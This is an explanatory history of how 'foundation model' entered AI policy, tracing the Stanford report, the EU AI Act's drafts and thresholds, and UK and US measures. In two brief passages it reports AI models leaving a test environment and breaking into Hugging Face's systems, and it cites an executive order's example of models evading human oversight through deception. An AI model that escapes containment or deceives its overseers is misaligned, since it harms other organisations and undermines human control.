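# How the Term "Foundation Model" Entered AI Policy

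## The Stanford term and the wording Europe already had, 2021 to 2022

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that developers train once on a broad body of data and then adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in August 2021. In 2023 the European Parliament, the UK government and the White House each adopted it in policy documents, and each soon replaced, narrowed or dropped it. It is unclear how much the term itself affected policy. European officials were already drafting rules for much the same technology under another name, and OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 would probably have drawn legislators' attention to the technology whatever it was called.

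### One model, many tasks

Developers make such a model in two steps, pretraining and adaptation. In pretraining, the model learns from a task that needs no human labelling. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, learned by predicting words missing from a sentence, and OpenAI's GPT models learned by predicting the next word. The answers are already in the text, so developers can use far more of it than people could label by hand. Developers then adapt the general model to a particular job. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of that job, or prompt it, which means describing the task in ordinary language without changing the model itself. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), could do many tasks passably from a prompt alone, including many that OpenAI had not explicitly trained it for.

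Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, gave this class of models its name and a two-part definition. A foundation model is any model "trained on broad data at scale" that also "can be adapted (e.g., fine-tuned) to a wide range of downstream tasks", where "downstream" refers to whatever people later build on the model. Neither part contains a number, so readers must judge how broad the data, how large the scale and how wide the range of tasks must be. That makes the definition awkward to use in a statute, though it is tolerable in a research programme.

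To turn a model into an AI system that people can use, a company may have to add other software modules, rules that restrict the output, or a classifier that catches toxic text. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot is a system, and OpenAI's Codex was the model inside it. Under the EU's final AI Act, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a model likewise needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system. Much of the later legal argument is about whether a rule applies to the model or the system, and therefore which company has to comply.

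### Why Stanford chose the word

The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) opened on 18 August 2021 inside Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). According to Stanford HAI's launch notice, *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021), it had more than 175 researchers from over ten departments, in fields that included law, economics and philosophy. They wanted a name that people outside machine learning could understand. In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, an October 2021 post, Bommasani and Liang described several weeks of debate and a tournament between candidate names in which everyone at the centre had a say. The rejected names included "inframodel", "platform model", "polymodel", "pluripotent model" and "universal model".

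The terms already in use also fell short. "Language model" was too narrow, since researchers were training similar models on images, proteins and computer code. "Self-supervised model" described only the training method, and "pretrained model" suggested that everything important happened after pretraining. Bommasani and colleagues granted that "general-purpose model" captured the range of uses, but rejected it and "multi-purpose model" because both "fail to capture their unfinished character and the need for adaptation". The EU later chose almost the same wording, "general-purpose AI model", for its legal category.

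"General-purpose" suggests a system that is ready to use, which draws attention to whoever made it. "Foundation" suggests something that is of no use until somebody builds on it, so the word implies at least two parties and some division of responsibility between them. It also implies that if the model fails, whatever is built on it fails too. CRFM did not mean the word as praise. Bommasani and Liang preferred "foundation" to "foundational" partly because "shaky foundations" is a natural phrase, and they thought the existing models were shaky in significant ways.

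The concern about weight has a technical basis, which Bommasani and colleagues called homogenization. Machine learning let many applications share one learning algorithm, deep learning let them share one network design, and foundation models let them share the trained model itself. By 2021 almost every leading language-processing model was adapted from one of a few models, such as BERT, RoBERTa, BART and T5. An improvement to one of these could benefit the whole field at once, but a bias in one could turn up in everything built on it. Developers could not list all the flaws in advance, because some of what large models do is emergent, meaning that it arises from training without anyone having designed or expected it.

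That reasoning could easily lead to the view that a regulator should inspect the few models at the source as well as the thousands of products downstream. The report goes partway towards this view under the slogan "think ecosystem, act model". Its ecosystem has five stages: data creation, curation, training, adaptation and deployment. Different organisations may carry out each stage. Since many researchers and practitioners work only on training, Bommasani and colleagues wanted steps that could be taken at that stage. They asked for the model to be measured on a representative set of possible later uses, and for a commitment to document the results. They compared this to the data sheets that accompany metals and plastics. A steelmaker can publish how much load its steel bears without knowing which bridge it will go into.

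The same pages also contain reasons not to rely on such tests. Bommasani and colleagues thought it easier to reason about the social impact of a specific system with specific users than about a model that might be used anywhere, and they held that nobody can fully assess a model's harms without knowing how people will deploy it. They allowed that a model capable of producing toxic text might be tolerable with the right precautions downstream. A model's defects therefore pass to the companies that build on it, but whether those defects hurt anyone depends partly on what the companies do about them. A legislator could fairly cite the report in support of rules on models or rules on uses.

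### The dispute over the name

Objections came within days. In Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*, Meredith Whittaker, faculty director of the AI Now Institute, said that Stanford had "renamed something that already had a name". She called this an attempt at erasure, arguing that anyone who searched for "foundation model" would not find the history of criticism that included Google's firing of Timnit Gebru. Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, was fired in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper on large language models.

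Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected instead to the agenda of the centre's first workshop. Part of the workshop dealt with how companies, governments and universities could develop these models together, who would benefit and who should answer for harm. Bender asked on Twitter whether "Don't" was a possible answer. In her view, the agenda assumed that people would use the models and left open only the conditions. The word "foundation" arguably implies the same, since people lay a foundation in order to build on it.

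Percy Liang, CRFM's director, told Tech Brew that "foundation" meant the base and "not the entire house", and that these foundations were shaky. In October, Bommasani and Liang replied more fully. They conceded that the new term might make people lose sight of earlier criticism, but denied that this justified saying "large language model" where it did not fit. They added that the name made the criticism more serious, because a flaw matters more in something others build on.

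The point about scope was sound, since CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and text, is a foundation model and not a language model. But Whittaker's worry that the new term would simply displace the old one was reasonable, because Bommasani and Liang accepted that the most prominent examples were language models, and Tech Brew had to correct an article implying that all of them were. Bommasani and Liang's answer to Bender was weaker. They wrote that the current trajectory was not inevitable and called for better data practices and wider access, but all of this concerns how to build the models, and they mostly left unanswered whether to build them at all.

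CRFM later softened one phrase. In August 2021, Tech Brew quoted wording that linked the name to "architectural stability, safety, and security". The corresponding sentence in the July 2022 revision uses "the gravity of these models", which is less likely to sound like a guarantee.

### Europe's "general purpose AI systems"

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act on 21 April 2021, four months before the Stanford report. The proposal followed the pattern of product-safety law. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes a scheme that sorts applications of AI into four levels of risk. The law bans the worst, places heavy requirements on high-risk uses, requires some transparency from a third group and leaves the rest alone.

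A system's level depends chiefly on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider has in mind and states in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. This approach works well for software sold to do one job but badly for a system like GPT-3, which has no single job and so fits no level.

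Negotiating papers from the Council of the EU, where member states' governments amend Commission proposals, show that three presidencies in a row had dealt with this difficulty before ChatGPT existed. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* instead dates it to ChatGPT's arrival in late 2022, when EU policymakers "suddenly faced" it. The Council presidency passes to a different country every six months, and that country chairs the Council and drafts its compromise texts.

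Slovenia went first and left such systems out. Its text of 29 November 2021, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added an Article 52a, under which a general purpose AI system had no intended purpose in the legal sense. Selling or using one would therefore not trigger any requirements by itself. The accompanying recital, which appears in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), listed image and speech recognition, video generation, question answering and translation as examples of what these systems do. A company that marketed a general purpose system for a regulated use, or built it into a product with such a use, would become the provider and take on the obligations. For example, if an insurance software firm built a tool for assessing applicants on another company's language model,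 the firm would have to comply, not the model's developer.

France reversed this on 13 May 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022) deleted Article 52a and put three new articles, 4a to 4c, in its place. They covered any general purpose system that someone might use as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Its provider had to

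- run a risk management process, govern the data used for training and testing, and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- write technical documentation, keep it for ten years and supply instructions for use;
- check its own compliance before sale and monitor the system afterwards;
- cooperate with companies building high-risk products on the system and give them the information they needed to comply.

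The list omitted two of the ordinary high-risk requirements, event logging and human oversight. Both make most sense for a finished product that people operate.

The French drafters dealt with the missing purpose by having each mention of a system's intended purpose in the high-risk rules refer instead to its *possible* use in a high-risk setting. This was a large change, because a provider's duties now depended on what others might do with its technology. Article 4a added that the rules applied even if the provider supplied only "a pre-trained model" and left the fine-tuning to the user. The drafts still said "system" throughout, but by May 2022 that word already covered a model on its own. The drafters also addressed adaptation, which CRFM feared a name like "general-purpose" would hide, through the value chain, the sequence of companies between the developer and the final user.

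The draft's exemptions were generous. They covered small and medium-sized enterprises, and any provider that explicitly ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. A developer of a widely used language model might have found that last condition hard to meet, but the draft did not specify how much expected misuse would defeat the exemption.

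The Czech presidency's final version, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), extended the whole chapter of high-risk requirements, including logging and human oversight, to general purpose systems. But these requirements would not apply until the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and adopted an implementing act, a secondary rule adapting them to this technology. The Commission had up to 18 months after the law's entry into force to do so, and the member states kept the final say. Only the duty to cooperate with downstream companies had no express delay. Providers could still exempt themselves by disclaimer, now by excluding "all" high-risk uses, and the exemption also removed the duty to cooperate.

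The member states' ambassadors approved this text unanimously on 18 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December, the date of its press release, *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022). The member states had therefore accepted that upstream developers should have duties before ChatGPT appeared, and the articles on the subject never used the words "foundation model". They had yet to decide most of what those duties would be.

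The definition was the weakest part of the Council's text. It counted a system as general purpose if its provider intended it "to perform generally applicable functions", gave much the same examples as the Slovenian recital, and added that such a system may be used in many contexts and form part of many other systems. It did not mention broad training data or scale, so an ordinary speech recogniser might qualify alongside GPT-3. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, published on the OECD's AI site, argued that the draft definitions made it hard to tell general-purpose systems from others, and called for a clear distinction between systems with a fixed purpose and systems without one.

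Specialists disagreed about the remedy. In *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms*, Alexandra Belias of the AI company DeepMind recommended adding criteria such as the range of tasks a model can perform, while Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, preferred to classify systems by their use. Andrea Miotti of the research lab Conjecture suggested borrowing a term that AI researchers already used and understood better, such as "foundation models".

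## The European Union, 2023 to 2026: from "foundation model" to "general-purpose AI model"

When ChatGPT appeared, the member states had nearly settled their position on the AI Act, but the European Parliament was still working on its own and so was better placed to respond. Its two lead committees approved a text on 11 May 2023, and the full Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. A new Article 28b introduced the term "foundation model" into the draft law, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk?*

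### Parliament's definition and duties

The definition came almost directly from Stanford. Article 3(1c) of the June amendments, officially published as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The first phrase is Stanford's word for word, and the last only replaces Stanford's "downstream" with "distinctive".

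Parliament added the middle phrase, which fit poorly with the rest. It made the definition depend partly on the developer's design, although one of Stanford's main observations was that large models acquire abilities that nobody designed. The official text also calls a foundation model "an AI system model", which blurs the distinction between systems and models that the new article depended on.

Parliament kept a separate definition of a general purpose AI system, and a recital explained that such a system could be built on a foundation model. Another recital excluded simpler pre-trained models with a limited set of applications, on the ground that they were easier to interpret and so less unpredictable. The definition contained no number. Parliament defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources above "a very high threshold" but did not say how high.

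Article 28b required the provider of a foundation model, before putting it on the market, to

- identify, reduce and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets subject to data governance, including checks for bias;
- achieve appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life;
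- reduce energy use and waste, once standards for this existed, and make consumption measurable;
- write technical documentation and instructions that would let downstream companies comply with the law;
- set up a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative AI had three more duties, which show the influence of ChatGPT most clearly. They had to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system, train the model with safeguards against producing illegal content, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* linked the summary requirement to rights holders' complaints about training on their work, and judged the documentation duties as a whole to be extremely extensive.

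The member states' 2022 text had tied a developer's duties to possible high-risk uses and let developers avoid them with a disclaimer. Article 28b applied the duties regardless of use, both to open-source models and to models available only through an online interface. Parliament's stated reason was that downstream companies had no control over how a foundation model was developed, which left them in a weak bargaining position.

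### CRFM tests the draft

The day after the vote, Stanford's CRFM published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which tested existing models against the new text. The researchers extracted 22 requirements for foundation model providers and kept the 12 that they could judge from public information. These covered data (three requirements), computing resources (two), the model itself (four) and its deployment (three). Parliament had not specified what would count as compliance, so the researchers wrote their own 0-to-4 scale for each requirement, for a maximum total of 48. The two lead authors scored ten providers independently. Their scores had a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.74 out of a possible 1, and the whole team then settled the differences.

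No provider scored close to full marks. Tech Brew (2023) reported 36 points for BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project; 27 for Google's PaLM 2; 25 for OpenAI's GPT-4; and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Anthropic's Claude, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous each scored below 10, according to Techzine's *Research*.

Most providers did worst on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and testing. Many listed risks, but few disclosed what they had done about them or whether it had worked, and none met the draft's requirement to explain which risks they could not mitigate. Klyman told Axios that outsiders therefore could not tell how risky some of the models were (*Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*, 2023).

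Open and closed developers fell short on different requirements. EleutherAI, which releases its models openly, scored 19 of 20 points for data and computing resources, while PaLM 2 scored 11 of 12 for deployment, which a company can monitor more easily when it controls access to the model. Taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement gave 42 points, so Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was feasible.

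That conclusion applies only to the 12 requirements they tested. They acknowledged that the other 10 included some of the most substantive, so the scores understate how hard full compliance would have been. The test mostly measured disclosure, and a well-documented model can still be dangerous. But it showed that a regulator could apply much of Article 28b to real models, and that in mid-2023 companies were not volunteering the information Parliament wanted.

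### The dispute in the trilogue

On the day of the June vote, Parliament, the Council and the Commission began the trilogue, the closed negotiation that settles a law's final text. They left the hardest subjects until autumn. A Council note of 17 October put foundation models on the agenda for the fourth political meeting, a week later.

Spain, which then held the Council presidency, proposed three tiers. A joint statement by the European AI Forum, Aleph Alpha and two other companies, *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), described transparency rules for every foundation model and additional requirements for "very capable" ones. The remaining tier covered general-purpose systems used at scale. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google urged negotiators to reject that tier and argued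 that the proposed thresholds might be poor measures of risk in such a young field.

The negotiators seemed close to agreeing on tiers at the 24 October meeting. Members of Parliament wanted the strictest rules for "high-impact" models, identified by criteria such as the amount of data, the number of parameters, computing resources and benchmark results. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that on 7 November Spain proposed giving the Commission exclusive power to investigate and enforce some of the obligations. Three days later the talks broke down. DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) attributed this to larger member states, chiefly France, Germany and Italy, which no longer accepted the approach.

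The three governments circulated their alternative on 18 November. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they argued that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". They wanted the law to regulate general-purpose AI systems and their uses, and to leave foundation models to "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. Developers would publish technical sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body could draw up guidelines, and sanctions would apply only after repeated breaches. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reported that the commitments would bind only the companies that signed up.

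The argument had some force, because the Act had begun as a law about uses, and the same model can draft a birthday greeting or screen job applicants. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) also described the three governments as acting under pressure from their domestic AI companies. But the proposal would have left downstream companies with checks they could not fully carry out. A firm that sells a recruitment tool can check how it treats applicants, but it cannot examine training data that the model's developer keeps secret. CRFM's results also gave little reason to expect that developers would disclose much under a code with no initial penalties.

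In a working document of 24 November, summarised by DLA Piper, members of Parliament accepted codes of practice as a supplement to transparency rules for all foundation models, provided that smaller companies, civil society and academics drew them up. Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, had already said that leaving the subject out of the law and delegating it to later measures was "not the desired scenario". AI experts warned the German government in an open letter on 28 November that an Act that did not cover foundation models would be a historic failure.

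### How the term changed

The term "foundation model" disappeared from the drafts within about two weeks. Spain's proposal of 7 November concerned "foundation models". On 19 November, the day after the three governments' paper, the Commission circulated a compromise that used the term "general-purpose AI models". The Spanish presidency used the new term in the draft articles it sent to member states on 28 November.

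None of these documents explains why the negotiators replaced "foundation model". The presidency of the Council of the EU came closest to giving a reason in its note of 28 November, which states that addressing general-purpose AI models "ensures that the approach is technology-neutral". France, Germany and Italy had appealed to the same principle when they opposed rules for foundation models, so the new name may have been partly an answer to them. It was also a convenient compromise, since the Council had written about "general purpose" systems and Parliament about foundation "models". The presidency described the draft as a merger of the two positions, which it thought arose from the same concerns.

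Parliament kept more of its position than the change of name suggests. The compromise included statutory rules for models themselves, which the three governments had opposed, though these rules were lighter than those in Article 28b. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The final definition, in Article 3(63), differs from Parliament's at nearly every point.

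| Element | Parliament, June 2023 | Presidency draft, November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | "trained on broad data at scale" | "including when trained with a large amount of data" | Much the same as the November draft |
| Generality | "designed for generality of output" | No separate condition | "displays significant generality" |
| Tasks | Can be adapted to "a wide range of distinctive tasks" | Can "competently perform" such a range | Capable of "competently performing" a wide range of "distinct tasks" |
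| Later use | Adaptation to tasks | Can be "integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications" | The same |
| Release | Covered in Article 28b, not in the definition | Irrelevant how the provider releases the model | Irrelevant how the provider places it on the market |
| Research | No exception in the definition | Excludes work before release | Excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release |

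In Parliament's version, a model had to be trained on broad data to count as a foundation model. The final Act drops the word "broad" and mentions training on a large amount of data only as an example, introduced by "including". That example still contains the phrase "self-supervision at scale", which also appears in the revised Stanford definition.

The change from "adapted" to "integrated" shifts the focus from altering a model to putting it inside a product. A company can integrate a model without fine-tuning it, as many do when they connect their software to a chatbot developer's service. Stanford had rejected "general-purpose" because the term hid the need for adaptation, and the Act's definition omits that need. But the definition keeps the idea that other companies build on the model, and it restores the word "downstream", which Parliament had removed.

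The word "competently" is new, and so is the requirement that a model "displays" generality, whatever its developer intended. Together they define the class by what a model can do. There is a good case for this, because a definition based on training would miss a model that acquired the same abilities by another method and would include one that learned little from broad data. But somebody has to decide what counts as competent and at how many tasks, preferably before the model goes on sale. As a rough marker, the Act's recitals treated models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, as significantly general.

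### Two tiers and two thresholds

In July 2025 the Commission's guidelines turned that marker into a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A model is presumed to belong to the class if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or audio, or produce images or video from text. The criterion is only indicative. A model above the threshold that can only transcribe speech is outside the class. This excludes ordinary speech recognisers, which the Council's 2022 wording might have covered. A model below the threshold can still belong if it is general and competent enough.

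A common approximation for language models is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in training. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

GPT-3 would therefore exceed the threshold, but only by a factor of three. BERT, one of Stanford's original examples, falls short by a factor of several hundred. CLIP doesn't meet the output criterion, whatever its size, because it generates neither language nor images. In practice, the EU's category is narrower than Stanford's, although its definition sounds at least as broad.

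The guidelines also reintroduced the idea of adaptation. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so most downstream developers fall outside these rules.

All providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation, give downstream companies the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they are classified as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of such models must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make them misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report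 serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

The threshold between the tiers changed late in the negotiations. The November draft set it at 10^26 FLOP and also presumed that models with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU belonged in the upper tier. The final Act lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP and made the number of business users one of several criteria that the Commission may weigh when it designates a model itself. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the higher threshold would have left the best-known model of the time in the lower tier. The final Act also limited the evaluation duty to the upper tier, whereas the draft had imposed it on every general-purpose model. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model does not present systemic risk.

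A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the upper tier. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The code resembles what France, Germany and Italy had asked for, except that companies that don't sign must still meet their legal duties in another way.

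### Enforcement and amendment

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Under the Act, the higher figure applies.

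The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In December, Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office assumed providers had already checked their tier, prepared their documentation and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Providers in the upper tier received additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, described supervision before August as very cooperative.

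Whether the Office can use its powers well is less certain. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, and by October *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) was reporting criticism of the pace and the resources. A weakness had already emerged in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

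The EU has amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a simplification package the Commission proposed in November 2025. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. None of these changes alters the definition of a general-purpose AI model or the thresholds. Because of the postponements, the rules for models, which the negotiators added late and nearly abandoned, are in force before most of the rules for high-risk uses around which the Commission designed the Act.

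## The United Kingdom and the United States, 2023 to 2026: from "foundation model" to "frontier model"

The British government adopted Stanford's term a few weeks before the European Parliament's committees voted on it. On 24 April 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. They modelled it on the taskforce that had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and it reported directly to them.

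### The British taskforce and the competition review

The first plan was largely economic. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go into infrastructure for foundation models and public service procurement, with the first pilots due within six months. The taskforce would also build "sovereign" capabilities so that public services could benefit from the technology. The announcement cited a prediction that this kind of AI would raise global GDP by 7% over a decade. The plan also covered safety, partly because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust. Donelan said the taskforce would prioritise safety.

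The balance shifted towards safety in June, when the government appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth, a technology investor, had argued in the *Financial Times* that April for slowing the race towards "God-like AI". The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research a key focus for the months before an international AI safety summit that Britain would host that autumn. AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models for this research. The announcement still mentioned better public services but not the pilots. It also described foundation models as "general-purpose AI systems", which suggests that officials saw little difference between Stanford's term and the older European one.

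Over the summer a third term came into wider use. In July, a paper on regulation by Markus Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. In September the UK government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, saying the new name reflected the team's role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI.

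For the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, the government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Under this definition, unlike Stanford's, a model can lose its status as better ones appear. GPT-3 is still a foundation model, but by 2023 it was no longer at the frontier. The new term suited a small team that wanted to test the newest models, because it left out the many older and weaker ones.

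At the summit Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute took over the research and testing, but most of the taskforce's original economic purpose, the work on public services and national capability, stayed with the technology department. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, by then technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

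Britain's Competition and Markets Authority used the term for longer. In May 2023 it opened a review of foundation models that covered competition and consumer protection but left safety to others. Its report that September set out principles for the market, including continued access for developers to data, computing power and expertise, and a real choice of models for businesses. In April 2024 it reported more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the same few companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia, and warned that these companies could use their position to shut out rivals. The authority was studying how companies come to depend on models that others control, which "foundation" describes better than "frontier".

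Neither use gave the term legal force in Britain. The government's white paper of March 2023 left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new statute, so no company had to work out whether its model was a foundation model, whereas some companies in the United States did.

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes technology with both civilian and military applications.

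The first part of the definition follows Stanford closely. The model "is trained on broad data" and "generally uses self-supervision", which Stanford's revised definition also says with slightly different grammar. It must be "applicable across a wide range of contexts", where Stanford wrote that it can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks. The definition replaces Stanford's vague "at scale" with a number, "at least tens of billions of parameters".

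The rest was new. A model met the definition only if it performed very well at tasks that seriously threatened national security, economic security, or public health or safety, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. The order gave three examples:

- making it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities;
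- evading human control or oversight through deception.

Stanford had treated the ease of adapting a model as the source of its usefulness, while the order also treated it as a source of danger. Under the last sentence of the definition, a model still qualified if its developer had added technical measures to stop people from using its dangerous abilities, such as training it to refuse certain requests. This was sensible, since users often find ways around such measures, and anyone who has a copy of the model may be able to train them away.

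The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop such models. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights (its parameters) and how the weights were protected, and give the results of adversarial tests. It would have been hard to know in advance which models were dangerous enough to qualify, so the order set an interim threshold based on training compute. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted primarily of biological sequences, such as DNA.

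The definition and the trigger picked out quite different models. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, had a version with 70 billion parameters, enough to satisfy the size clause. Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens. The approximation used above for GPT-3 gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 8 × 10^23 FLOP,

less than a hundredth of the general threshold. Even GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, fell short by a factor of five. The trigger was therefore aimed at models that companies had yet to build.

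The lower threshold had the opposite effect. Developers had to report a model trained mainly on protein or DNA sequences once its training passed 10^23 operations, even though such a model is hardly "trained on broad data" and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. The government was more worried about what these models could do than about whether they met Stanford's definition of a foundation model.

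Companies also had to report large computing clusters, including any with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second and fast enough connections between its machines. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. A month is more realistic, because real training runs use only part of the theoretical capacity. The government could learn of a cluster capable of producing a reportable model before anyone had trained one on it.

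### The open-weights report and the limits of the category

The order also called for a study of dual-use foundation models whose weights are publicly available. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the study in July 2024. The agency advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

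The report used "foundation model" as a synonym for "dual-use foundation model". NTIA's *Glossary* notes that AI researchers used the term more broadly, without the minimum number of parameters, and cites the Stanford report for this wider sense. It also notes that not all foundation models have dual-use capabilities. The shorthand was convenient, but it applied the name of a very large class to a small, possibly empty, part of it. Someone who read that the government had studied the risks of open foundation models could easily have assumed that the study covered all of them.

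NTIA was also sceptical of the order's third example. In a glossary note, it called loss of human control "as-yet speculative" and said that AI agents could not yet perform complex, open-ended tasks independently. That judgement was soon out of date, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face two years later.

The definition also left out some harms. It covered threats to security, economic security, and public health and safety, but not discrimination, privacy or consumer protection. Elsewhere in the order, Biden warned that AI had deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare. Yet causing thousands of recruitment tools to reject qualified applicants would not have made a model a dual-use foundation model. Rights advocates could therefore object that the category covered security alone and drew the government's closest attention away from harms that were already happening.

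There were good reasons to keep the category narrow, however. The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a law about supplying the country's defence, which would have been a weak basis for demanding reports on biased recruitment software. Whether a model discriminates also depends largely on how an employer uses it, and civil rights law already applied to the employer, whereas a model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous in the hands of anyone who obtains it. But these reasons don't justify NTIA's use of "foundation model" as the name for the narrow category, because the term then no longer reflects Stanford's concern with inherited bias.

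The category did not last long as law. The Commerce Department proposed a rule on quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not completed it when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The definition remained in technical guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST had used it in advice on secure software development, and its online glossary still had an entry for *dual-use foundation model* in May 2026.

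### California and New York

After the revocation, the states did most to keep the term in law. California's first attempt to regulate large models, Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, had not depended on the term. It applied to "covered models", which it identified by training compute and cost. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

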